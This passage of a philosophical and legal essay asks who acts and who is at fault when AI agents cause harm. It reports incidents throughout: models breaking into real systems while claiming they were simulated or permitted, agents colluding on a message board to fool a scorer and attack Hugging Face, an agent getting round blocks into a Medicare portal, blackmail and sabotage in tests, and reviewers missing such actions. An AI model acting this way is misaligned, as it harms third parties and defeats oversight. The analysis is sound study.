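Researchers already knew that models leave things out of their reasoning, a finding for which Anthropic cites its own tests of Mythos 5 and work by Betley and colleagues (2026). Mythos 5's run looks like a much longer version of the "nudged reasoning" that Macar and colleagues produced with a professor's hint. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, so a reader looking for a lie would have found none. The bias was in how the model interpreted each new piece of evidence, and a reader could detect it only by comparing those interpretations with someone else's.

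Faithfulness also seems to vary from claim to claim within a model's reasoning. In Macar and colleagues' reruns of the blackmail scenario, deleting a model's remarks about survival changed very little. In the internal research model, however, one sentence about whether the environment was real could raise the rate of stopping from 0 to 100 per cent. Before relying on a stated reason, an investigator should therefore change the circumstance it refers to and see whether the action changes. Opus 4.7's claim to have permission does well on this test, while Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation does badly until the contrary evidence is overwhelming.

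Skipping the test can mislead automated reviewers as well as human readers. One automated reviewer flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when the stated reasoning had led it to treat the targets as simulated, and about 50 per cent when the researchers removed that reasoning.

A model's explanation is also easier to judge if we know how often it gives the same one elsewhere. Claude models do much of their training on mock websites and applications, where "this is only a simulation" is true. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model used that as an excuse for reckless or dishonest behaviour, and in one it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card. These excuses became rarer as training went on, so the training wasn't obviously rewarding them, and Anthropic hasn't found a single cause of the bias towards assuming a simulation. But a model that has usually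 been right to think it is in a simulation may go on thinking so when it is wrong, and its claim then reflects its training more than the evidence it has just seen.

Anthropic thinks one decision made things worse. It had trained a version of Mythos 5 on some impossible tasks, where it rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It released another version, trained without these tasks, because staff found it more usable and weak evidence suggested that the tasks made the model lazy. It now calls leaving them out a mistake. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, while a version trained on a wider range of such tasks averaged about 2.8.

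Later models behave better, though their own accounts remain a problem. In a simulated version of the incidents, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the test can't show what they would do if they mistook a real environment for a simulation. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a further improvement. In tests that mostly couldn't be solved without escaping a closed environment, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also says more often than other recent Claude models that it suspects it is being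 tested, which makes its good conduct in tests harder to interpret.

### What did Mythos 5 believe?

Those who hold the instrument view, that only people act, will answer that the model believed nothing. Anthropic and its testing partner left a connection open, set no limits on where the model could look, and didn't watch the runs as they happened. In its July account, Anthropic came close to this view when it said it was approaching the repairs as though it alone were responsible. But it reached that position by attributing a false belief to the models, which defenders of the instrument view would say they can't have. The September retraction should hardly trouble these defenders, because closing the connection would have prevented all four incidents whatever the models believed. But the next tester wouldn't have learned from that fix that a notice refusing access mostly stops Opus 4.7,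 or that Mythos 5 needs a flat statement of fact.

An interpretationist will find it hard to say what Mythos 5 believed, because the two halves of Davidson's principle of charity give conflicting answers. If we assume that it was mostly right about the evidence, as the separate instances were, it believed that the internet was real. If we assume that it was consistent, it believed that the internet was simulated, because it said it wouldn't attack real targets and went on attacking. Smolin and Wilder's method of fitting one degree of belief to many outputs would also be difficult to apply, because the model's answers shifted with the audience and gave way when challenged. An interpretationist can say that the belief changed during the run, or that the model had no settled belief. Either is more accurate than saying it was sure. We can best predict its behaviour by assuming that it treated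 its surroundings as simulated unless it was told outright that they weren't.

On the view that an agent's own reasons determine how its action should be described, there should be a fact about what led to the attack. Mythos 5 may have gone ahead because it thought the target was simulated. Or its drive to finish the task may have produced both the attack and the sentences about a simulation, in which case those sentences didn't give its reason. The effect of the flat statement suggests that the belief contributed to the attack, and the estimate that shrank under questioning suggests that the drive to finish did too. People get into the same state. A driver in a hurry scrapes a parked car, glances back and decides that the mark was already there. He may really believe it, and if a passer-by told him that he had just made the mark, he would get out and leave a note. But if somebody else had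 been driving, he would have seen at once that the mark was fresh.

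## Whether the actor is the model, one run of it, a character or a group

The name "Mythos 5" applies to the instance that carried out the attack, the others that judged the evidence, and the hundreds of reruns that answered the researchers' questions. We need to know what the name refers to before we can say what Mythos 5 was doing. This problem doesn't arise when a driver scrapes a parked car, because the person who hit the car is also the one who glanced back at the mark and ought to leave a note.

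The actor could be the trained model, a file of numbers that a company copies onto many machines. It could be one instance of that model, or the character that the text presents, such as Alex, the assistant in the blackmail scenario. If several instances work together, the actor could be the group. It could also be the whole system, including the company that runs the agent and sets its permissions.

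### The file and the thread

The model is the natural choice of actor when we want to predict what will happen next time. For example, the low rate at which Anthropic's internal research model stopped in reruns describes the model's tendency in that situation. The original run stopped, but a single run has no rate. A model is also a file that does nothing until somebody runs it, and the same file may be deleting one company's monitoring code while it repairs another's. The model is therefore a poor choice when we want to say what deleted the code.

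An instance seems more like something that acts, but it's hard to say where it is. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) discuss an argument by the philosopher Jonathan Birch. Data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas may process successive steps of one conversation. Only the text continues, so Birch concludes that the lasting companion people seem to meet in a conversation is an illusion. Similarly, a new doctor who takes over a patient's notes doesn't become the old doctor. Keeling and Street reply that two runs of one model are more alike than two doctors. If the new doctor were an exact duplicate of the old one, memories included, the change would matter much less. They admit that their reply doesn't cover services that switch between different models during a conversation.

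Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to a thread (a conversation and its memory), rather than to the abstract model or a piece of hardware. He calls this entity a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which leaves open whether it also has a genuine mind. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* retells his comparison with an online shopping cart. The cart runs on machines all over the world, but a shopper can put a book in it today and find it there tomorrow. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that Chalmers concentrates on mechanics and neglects the experience of these conversations. But the mechanics matter most for anyone asking who deleted a file, because they determine which text could have influenced which command. If a coding agent writes a plan and deletes the file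 ten steps later, the thread connects the plan to the deletion, whichever machines ran those steps.

The thread is therefore the best default answer to "what acted?", but a thread, unlike a person, can be copied. Researchers can continue the copies in a hundred ways, and some may attack a company while others stop, but none of those continuations is what the original run did. The operator's software can also shorten a thread's record, and Mythos 5's answers changed when that happened. Chalmers draws parallels with *Severance*, a television series about office workers whose memories of work and home are kept separate. We might hesitate to blame the man at home for what he did at the office. But an employer deciding whether to let him back into the building would still count it against him, because the same man will turn up. A company has the same reason to care about the model as well as the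 thread.

### Playing a part

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) proposed thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. A model learns from novels, screenplays and news reports how all sorts of people talk. When instructed to act as a polite assistant, for example, it writes what such an assistant would say. On this view, the model has no beliefs or aims of its own, and the character only appears to have them. When a chatbot talks about protecting itself from its users, it is playing a part familiar from science fiction.

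Shanahan and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's character is unsettled at first and becomes more definite as the conversation goes on. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot told to think of an object doesn't choose one. It gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and when the player gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the player makes it answer again from the same point, it may name a different object. Similarly, an investigator who asks what an agent had in mind at the start of a run may be asking about something that wasn't settled until later. A model can avoid this by privately writing down its choice first, and agents that write out their reasoning have the chance to do so.

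We can't tell from an agent's use of "I" whether the model, one run of it, a character or a group acted. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a character trying to preserve itself might save certain servers, every running copy, or only the current conversation. According to a reply they got from ChatGPT, its "I" sometimes meant the instance they were talking to and sometimes ChatGPT as a whole.

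They were writing mainly about models that had only learned to predict text, and they warned that further training might blur the distinction between the model and its characters. Commercial models go through a great deal of further training. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that this training brings out and refines one character, the Assistant, and that users interact with something like a character in a story the model is writing. They leave open whether anything besides the Assistant drives the model's behavior, and describe a range of views. At one extreme, the model is a "masked shoggoth" (a monster from horror fiction) that uses the Assistant as a puppet for its own ends.

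Keeling and Street think there is no puppeteer behind an AI's character. Their argument starts with two friends, Roberta and Callum, playing Dungeons and Dragons. Roberta plays a ruthless queen, and Callum can predict the queen's next move from the queen's wish to keep order at court. But he can predict it just as well from Roberta's beliefs about the queen and her own wish to keep the game going. Roberta's mind also explains what happens when she steps out of character, so there is no need to suppose that the queen has a mind too.

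Keeling and Street can't find anything in a chatbot to take Roberta's place. Several models may produce one character's lines, and Keeling and Street cite evidence from Marks and colleagues that, outside a dialogue between a user and an assistant, a trained model may produce text that makes little sense as the product of a mind. They conclude that it's simplest to credit the character with beliefs and aims. Two users can make rival predictions about a chatbot and see which is right. By contrast, if Chuck, the stranded man who befriends a volleyball in the film *Cast Away*, were joined by his brother, nothing about the ball would lead them to agree on what it wanted. The argument relies on interpretationism, which Keeling and Street assume without defending.

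The role a model is given explains only part of its behaviour. In the simulated AI laboratory of Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro often secretly sabotaged the experiment, while most other models playing the same research agent never did. Something about Gemini therefore made a difference, just as Roberta's sense of humour might carry over to the queen she plays. Keeling and Street could reply that the models turned the same instructions into different characters. But then describing what the character tends to do is much the same as describing what the model tends to do in that role, and an investigator needn't choose between the two.

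*Clement Dumas's Shortform* adds that a character may influence the model that produces it. Dumas retells an anecdote about stories written by a model, in which a character introduces a magic book and says that whatever it writes there will shape the rest of the story. When the character writes in the book, the words do shape the story because they become part of the model's context. An agent's written plan can guide its later commands in the same way.

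### When a line becomes a threat

Suppose an agent that handles a telephone company's accounts writes to a customer, "Pay by Friday or we will cut off your phone." The model has continued a familiar kind of letter, the character, a stern clerk, has made a threat, and the company has threatened its customer. The last description matters most to the customer, because the company can cut off his phone whether or not anything inside the computer meant the threat. In the blackmail scenario, the firm that installed Alex didn't want its assistant to threaten an executive, so "The company threatened Kyle" would be a poor description of that email, even though the company's own system sent it.

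An actor who shouts "I'll kill you" on stage threatens nobody, because everyone in the theatre knows it's a play. But a swindler who poses as a doctor is lying to his patients, because they don't know he's playing a part. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) treats our dealings with chatbots as make-believe, from which we can learn as we learn from fiction. That may suit a customer who asks when a shop closes, but it doesn't suit the man whose phone is about to go dead, because he hasn't agreed to take part in make-believe.

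Lying is asserting something one believes is false so that somebody will believe it. Threatening is presenting harm as the consequence of refusal in order to get one's way. A threat needn't be sincere, since a robber with an empty gun still threatens the cashier. An agent's sentence is therefore its own lie or threat only if the agent is using the words for their effect on the reader.

Shanahan and colleagues don't think a chatbot can literally lie, but they explain how to tell when it's behaving like a liar. If it's making things up, its answers will vary widely when someone regenerates them many times. If it has learned something false, it will keep giving the same wrong answer. If it's playing a deceiver, its answers should depend on what the listener knows. In their example, a dishonest car dealer has one buyer who knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another who knows the reverse.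 The dealer has to mislead the first about the age and the second about the mileage, so anyone who plays both buyers can catch him. We could test the coding agent by asking whether the monitoring still works, first as somebody who can check and then as somebody who can't. If it told the truth only to the person who could check, that would be good evidence that it was trying to deceive.

The blackmail could be tested in a similar way. Suppose the emails showed that Kyle's wife already knew about the affair. An agent using the affair as leverage would then have no reason to threaten to reveal it, but one that was merely writing the expected blackmail scene might do so anyway. The test can't distinguish a blackmailer from a model playing an intelligent blackmailer, because both would drop the threat. But little difference remains between them once the performance responds this closely to the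 facts and the model can send real emails. Shanahan and colleagues accept that the distinction then looks "a little moot", and that a user tricked into sending real money would not be comforted by it.

In the experiment, Kyle didn't exist, so nobody received a threat. If the model thought he was real, it was trying to threaten someone, like a man who shoots at a dummy he mistakes for his enemy. If it thought he was fictional, it may only have been writing a scene.

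### A message board and an attack

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

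*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened during six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

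ExploitGym's designers estimate that for 30 to 40 per cent of its programs, the specified weakness can't produce the flag, which makes those tasks impossible to complete as instructed. The agent that started the message board had one of these tasks and asked the others for ideas. Within hours, agents had found another way to work out the flags, but they believed that the scorer would read their records and reject flags obtained that way. They spent days trying to fool this check. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI never made it, so the agents could have passed by handing in the flags they had.

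This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were trying to find data stored there, including records of other runs, that might show how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues classified the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, using GPT-5.6 Sol, which could assign each agent several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or reaching it | 97 |
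| Finding solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Getting shared equipment or credentials | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was learning about the scorer for about 60 of them and finding solutions or records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand the scorer rather than to steal answers. The two aims overlap, since a record of another run might help with both. But many agents already believed their task had no proper solution, which makes stealing answers the less likely aim. They also knew the attack was outside their instructions. One wrote "We should continue" after noting this and adding that the task was impossible and its peers were taking part in the attack.

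Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the rest. One, urged on by another agent, tried an experiment that might crash its run. It never reported back, so the others warned everyone not to repeat the experiment. Another, KAM1196A, promised to disable the program it was supposed to break into, so that the others could see what happened, but then tried to delay. A third agent told KAM1196A that it had already spoiled its own chances and that the result would "save hundreds". It wrote back that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that "continuity and fairness says go", and it apparently went ahead.

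The investigators give several reasons for caution. They couldn't question the research model. Many records were millions of tokens long, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Other instances of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. The investigators didn't have time to check its classification of motives carefully. They estimate that they had a little over 90 per cent of the message board activity up to July 13, when their study period ended. Their remit didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Logs also need to be checked, because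 about 7 per cent of the records contained results that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests.

They saw the word "PHASEONE" in many messages and first took it for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. On their third visit, they learned that it was an agent's name and usually referred to the agent that had organised much of the work.

### Whose aim was it?

Most of the agents that joined seem to have wanted to learn how the scorer worked, so the simplest answer is that each instance had this aim. KAM1196A is a harder case because the experiment was likely to ruin its own task. Under Duff's test, an agent that wanted only to pass would have regarded such an experiment as a failure, however much the others learned from it. KAM1196A seems to have wanted the others to learn about the scorer, but a single instance can have that aim, just as one soldier can want his side to win.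 The agents' use of "we" doesn't show whether the aim belonged to one instance or to the group, because they often used the word for a single run. One agent weighed what the "team" would gain against "our chance", meaning its own.

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents in their own right. Such a group has beliefs and aims, acts on them, and keeps them reasonably consistent. Taking a majority vote on every question won't always keep them consistent. Suppose three agents agree to try a trick only if their task is impossible and the trick would fool the scorer. If one agent believes both conditions hold, another believes only the first, and the third believes only the second, a majority will accept each condition but vote against the trick. The group's votes then conflict with its own agreement.

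| | Is the task impossible? | Would the trick work? | Should we try it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each condition, but a majority also rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The group could avoid this inconsistency by voting only on the conditions and accepting the conclusion. It would then try the trick even though two of its three members think it shouldn't, and it would be natural to call the decision the group's own.

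The agents on the message board had some arrangements of this kind. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a successor with the same task and a larger budget. At its most active, the successor sent about a tenth of all the assignments. Agents could claim a job, put it on hold or veto a proposal. One agent wanted to email the owner of a dataset and asked for consent. Another vetoed the email because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. When the agent in charge of a shared file went silent, another announced a countdown, waited for objections and took over the file. The agent previously in charge thanked its replacement when it came back.

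These arrangements often broke down. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and then went ahead. Another accidentally posted under someone else's name and set off an action, after which some agents began signing their messages. The attack on Hugging Face began when one agent announced that it had found a way to get at the company's data, and hundreds dropped their other work to go after it. The agents did not decide on the attack together. The successor that had organised much of the earlier work sent some assignments for it and then seems to have stopped taking part. Agents can share an aim, and even a system for recording who is doing what, without forming a single agent.

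Nearly all the attackers also ran on the same model, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a group decision than agreement among 700 people would be. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main period of the attack, over 90 per cent quickly joined. If the model joins nine times in ten when it reads such messages, about 480 of them would join even without a group decision. An OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's requests. A shared tendency explains the division of labour less well, because what one agent did depended on which jobs others had claimed.

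The best reading is that most instances had the aim themselves, and that some aimed to get the answer for everyone. A few small teams that respected holds and vetoes may have come close to being group agents for some hours, but the 700 as a whole did not. It could be argued that neither the instances nor the group had any aim, because each instance was only playing a member of a swarm. As with the blackmail, this makes little difference once the instances use real credentials against a real company while playing that part.

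At least one instance noticed that another agent had probably uploaded malicious files to Hugging Face, called this malicious activity and decided not to take part. If it ran on the same model as most of the attackers, "the model attacked Hugging Face" is only loosely true, as a generalization with exceptions. Its refusal also shows that an agent could learn of the attack without adopting its aim. The group could still have had an aim, since a firm can pursue a policy that one of its employees refuses to work on.

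We don't know how much credit this instance deserves. Like the internal research model's decision to stop, its refusal may have been a fluke. We would have to rerun it repeatedly from just before the refusal to find out whether it would usually refuse.

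## Whether fault requires intention

People can be at fault for harm they never intended. A driver who kills a cyclist while reading a text message may go to prison even though he meant no harm. Lawyers therefore grade fault, with intention as the highest grade. An investigator who can't establish what a coding agent was trying to do may still be able to establish a lower grade of fault.

### The grades of fault

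The best-known list of mental elements is in the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code (1962), a model statute that many American states have drawn on. The Code defines four, and strict liability requires none of them. Suppose a human programmer, Ruth, deletes the monitoring file, and staff can no longer see her commands.

| Grade | What it requires | How Ruth could meet it | What an investigator has to find out |
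|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is her "conscious object" | She deletes the file so that staff can't watch her | What she was aiming at |
| Knowledge | She is aware that the result is practically certain | She wants only speed, but knows that staff will lose sight of her commands | What she expected to happen |
| Recklessness | She consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | She suspects that the file does the monitoring, and deletes it without checking | Whether she noticed the risk |
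| Negligence | She should be aware of such a risk but isn't | She never wonders what a file called monitor.py does | What there was to notice |
| Strict liability | No mental element | She deletes the file | What happened, and who answers for it |

Recklessness and negligence also require conduct that falls far below what we would expect of a law-abiding or reasonable person in the same situation. The Code confines strict liability mainly to minor offences that carry a fine, but civil courts apply it more widely, for example to makers of defective products.

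The dispute over whether the coding agent was reducing delay or escaping oversight is about purpose. Duff's failure test is relevant because it concerns which result the agent needed. But if the agent wanted only speed and knew that staff would lose sight of its commands, a person in its position would still have acted knowingly, which is the second-highest grade of fault and is often enough for liability. Under the Code, killing someone purposely or knowingly is murder, so Anscombe's man at the pump, who knew about the poison and was only doing his job, would be a murderer.

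A person can also have different grades of fault for different parts of one act, because the Code applies its mental elements to each part of an offence separately. The man with the saw cuts the plank purposely, but if he should have realised that it was Smith's, he is negligent about whose it was. The Code can therefore grade his fault under the description "cutting Smith's plank", even though he did not realise that it applied.

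Cano Córdoba proposes his intention quotient to help determine responsibility when an autonomous system causes unintended harm. The quotient can't distinguish an intended result from one that was only foreseen, or a wrong aim from a false belief, so a high score can justify an inquiry into fault but can't establish the degree of fault.

### The Claude incidents by analogy

The next table applies the grades to three of the models that broke into real systems during Anthropic's tests. We grade them by analogy, as we would a person who had done the same with the same information. The grades are not legal findings.

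| Question | What the model did | The grade for a person | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of a risk | Mythos 5 noticed signs that the registry was real, then published its package there | Reckless, if some doubt remained | Negligent, if it had sincerely ruled the risk out |
| Mistake about permission | Opus 4.7 entered a system that it took to be a real company's, and said it had permission | Entered purposely, but at most reckless about permission | Knowing, if it didn't really believe it had permission |
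| Misreading of evidence | The internal research model examined the evidence at length and decided that the internet was a replica | Negligent, if a careful person would have read the evidence correctly | No fault, if the instructions made the mistake reasonable |

The Code sets no figure for a substantial risk, because how much risk is acceptable depends on the reason for taking it. A surgeon may operate when the patient has a one-in-twenty chance of dying. Under questioning, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. The only benefit of taking that risk was a test score, and few people would think that a good reason to accept a one-in-twenty chance of attacking a stranger.

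Under the Code, someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists also counts as knowing it, unless he actually believes that it doesn't exist. Suppose a person in Mythos 5's position read the evidence selectively and talked himself into believing that the registry was simulated. He wouldn't count as knowing that it was real. A colleague who read the same evidence honestly, still doubted that the registry was simulated and went ahead would be assigned a higher level of fault for the same harm. That seems too lenient toward the person who deceived himself. The usual answer is that he is still negligent because he formed his belief carelessly, but many offences, including some computer offences, require more than negligence.

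When Anthropic blamed "recklessness" in September, it meant a general tendency. The Code applies the word to a particular act and requires awareness of the risk at the time. A model could have the tendency Anthropic described and still be only negligent each time, if it never notices the danger. Calling those acts reckless in the Code's sense would overstate the model's awareness of the risk, but not how dangerous the model was.

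Negligence is also hard to apply to a language model, because it compares the wrongdoer with a reasonable person, and it isn't obvious who that would be. One possible comparison is with the separate instances that Anthropic asked to judge Mythos 5's evidence, much as a court might ask a defendant's colleagues how they would have interpreted the same evidence. This would be unfair to Mythos 5 unless those instances had also seen its instructions, and too lenient if every instance of the model shared a blind spot that a competent human tester doesn't have.

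### Looking for the programmer's knowledge

If a court won't attribute a state of mind to a program, it can look for one in the person who wrote it. Singapore's Court of Appeal did this in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a contract dispute. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 used a program to trade on it. In April 2017, an error on Quoine's side cut off the flow of market prices, and B2C2's program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the going rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

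Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake and that B2C2 couldn't take advantage of it. Under contract law, this depended on what B2C2 knew about the mistake, but nobody at B2C2 had been watching when the two sides' programs made the trades. The majority therefore considered what the programmer knew. He had set the extreme price as a fallback for when the program lacked market data. The judges asked whether he had known, then or at any time before the trades, that only a mistaken buyer would accept such a price, and whether he had meant to exploit the mistake. They found no such knowledge, and B2C2 won.

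Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He considered the mistake so obvious that B2C2 shouldn't have kept the profit.

The majority's method suits a program that does exactly what its programmer specified. B2C2's programmer chose the price himself, but nobody at the coding agent's developer wrote an instruction to delete monitoring files. At most, the developer knew when it released the model that the model sometimes deletes things it shouldn't. Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, says in Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* that people set an agent's goals and provide its tools, but the agent decides how to reach those goals. The majority's approach will therefore often lead to the finding that nobody knew. Mance's question can always be answered, because it doesn't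 depend on finding a person who had the knowledge at the time.

### The Medicare files

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into files on an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents a minister tabled in parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a portal for statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

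OpenAI later told the agency that runs the portal that its model had found a way to make the server run commands sent through the public reporting page, without a private account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, but the company didn't email the agency until September 10.

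The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that blocks were telling the agent "no" and that it had found a way round them. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that his deputy, Richard Marles, said the agent had chosen to "scale the fence". In a statement quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI said its models had "attempted to look up answers" and had taken "actions we did not intend".

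These descriptions could all be true at once. The agent may have been looking up an answer by getting round a block, just as the man at the pump fills the cistern by moving his arm. OpenAI's remark about intention concerns its own intentions, so it leaves open whether the model understood that it had no permission. The agent's earlier attempt at the health institute is some evidence that it was after data it couldn't get openly. In September, Marles had called the agent's contact with other government sites "entirely normal" because it had obtained only public information from them. A failed attempt to get non-public data would also yield only public information, so he may be right about what the agent obtained, but "entirely normal" poorly describes what it was doing.

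In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, Blaine Hattie, a lawyer in private practice, said the likely offence was unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data. He couldn't say whether anyone had committed it. Under Australia's Criminal Code, the accused must intend to cause the access and know that it is unauthorised. Hattie pointed out that an AI agent has no legal personality, so he thought it couldn't have intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove that the person or company that deployed the agent had both, which he thought would be very difficult if the agent had acted in ways its operator didn't direct or foresee.

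OpenAI says it learned of the access only in August. If so, nobody whose knowledge would count knew about it in June, even if the agent may have. The Criminal Code does allow a court to attribute a mental element to a company whose corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. A prosecutor might begin with the view of Dana McKay, a computing academic at RMIT in Melbourne, who told Information Age that it was "a bit disingenuous" to call the models misaligned, because they are "programmed to overcome obstacles". But teaching a system to persist isn't the same as tolerating break-ins, and a company could answer that it also trains its models to respect limits.

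Australian ministers have said little about this question. In September, Marles said the incident "definitely does raise questions about whether the law has been broken", and a taskforce was to consider whether to refer it to the police. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that in November the Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry they had begun no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, which leaves open whether there was an offence. The article also states that the agent broke no current law, but cites no authority for this. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese didn't directly respond when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it hadn't technically broken the law. No Australian authority appears to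 have said publicly whose state of mind would determine whether there was an offence.

The government has instead accepted a recommendation to consider changing the criminal law. One option is a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if it was responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct and didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Under that offence, a prosecutor would need to show what the company should have done in advance, but not that anyone there knew about the break-in.

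The drafters will still have to decide what counts as harmful conduct by a model. Since 2024, Australia has had an offence of failing to prevent foreign bribery, which a company can commit when an associate, such as an employee, bribes a foreign official for its benefit. The company has a defence if it had adequate procedures to prevent this. But the associate must have offered a bribe, which requires an improper purpose. An AI version of the offence would have to either attribute a mental element to the model or define its conduct without one. Without a mental element, an agent that opens the wrong file by accident could meet the definition, and liability would depend entirely on what steps were reasonable.

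### Judging the people behind the agent

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the American law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that liability for AI programs should not depend on intention. They argue that existing programs don't have intentions as people do, so requiring intention would give anyone who uses them an immunity. For example, an American politician who sues for defamation over a false statement must show that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. If a chatbot invents the statement and nobody at the company has seen it, a court that looks for knowledge may find none.

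Ayres and Balkin propose two remedies, both already used in other parts of the law. A court can ascribe an intention, for instance by presuming that an actor intends the foreseeable consequences of what it does. Or it can apply an objective standard, such as reasonable care, which doesn't depend on what anyone actually thought. In either case, the people and companies that design, deploy and use the program are responsible for what it does. Employers are already responsible for much of what their employees do at work, and on this approach a company shouldn't be able to lower its duty of care by replacing an employee with a program.

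This is close to Hilbert's view, but it doesn't depend on his claim that every machine's output expresses a chain of human intentions, or on Ayres and Balkin being right about machines. Even if the coding agent did intend to escape oversight, the company that gave it permission to delete the monitoring file may have been careless, just as a shop that hires a known thief to mind the till is careless although the thief steals on purpose.

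California has adopted part of this approach by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still present other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

Those exceptions limit what the statute achieves. A company in California can no longer say "the agent did it by itself", but it can still argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen the deletion. This resembles Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap, but in a form that a court can test. The plaintiff can answer with earlier incidents, safety tests or the developer's warnings. The focus on foreseeability seems right, because what the owner could have foreseen is much better evidence of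 carelessness than whether the agent acted autonomously.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, without requiring fault. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning after its release. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to implement the directive, and the new rules cover products that reach the market after that date. Manufacturers can still escape liability in some circumstances, for example if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict that defence.

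An injured person who relies on the directive needn't show what the AI system was trying to do, or what anyone at the manufacturer knew. But the directive compensates only individuals, and only for injury, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for things used solely for work. The company that lost its monitoring file therefore couldn't use the directive. The Medicare incident would also be hard to bring under it, because the agent was an internal one being tested, not a product on the market. Victims in such cases need an ordinary negligence claim or a statute written for the purpose. The European Commission had proposed a companion directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but dropped it in 2025.

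### Agents that obey the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to design AI agents that refuse to break important laws, even when the user orders them to. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to whoever controls them and willing to commit crimes for that person. Human subordinates sometimes refuse illegal orders out of conscience or fear of prison, which limits what a dictator or gang leader can do. An agent with neither removes that limit. Punishing the user afterwards may also fail, because the user may be untraceable, penniless or immune from prosecution. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law can impose duties on AI agents themselves without granting them rights or treating them as legal persons.

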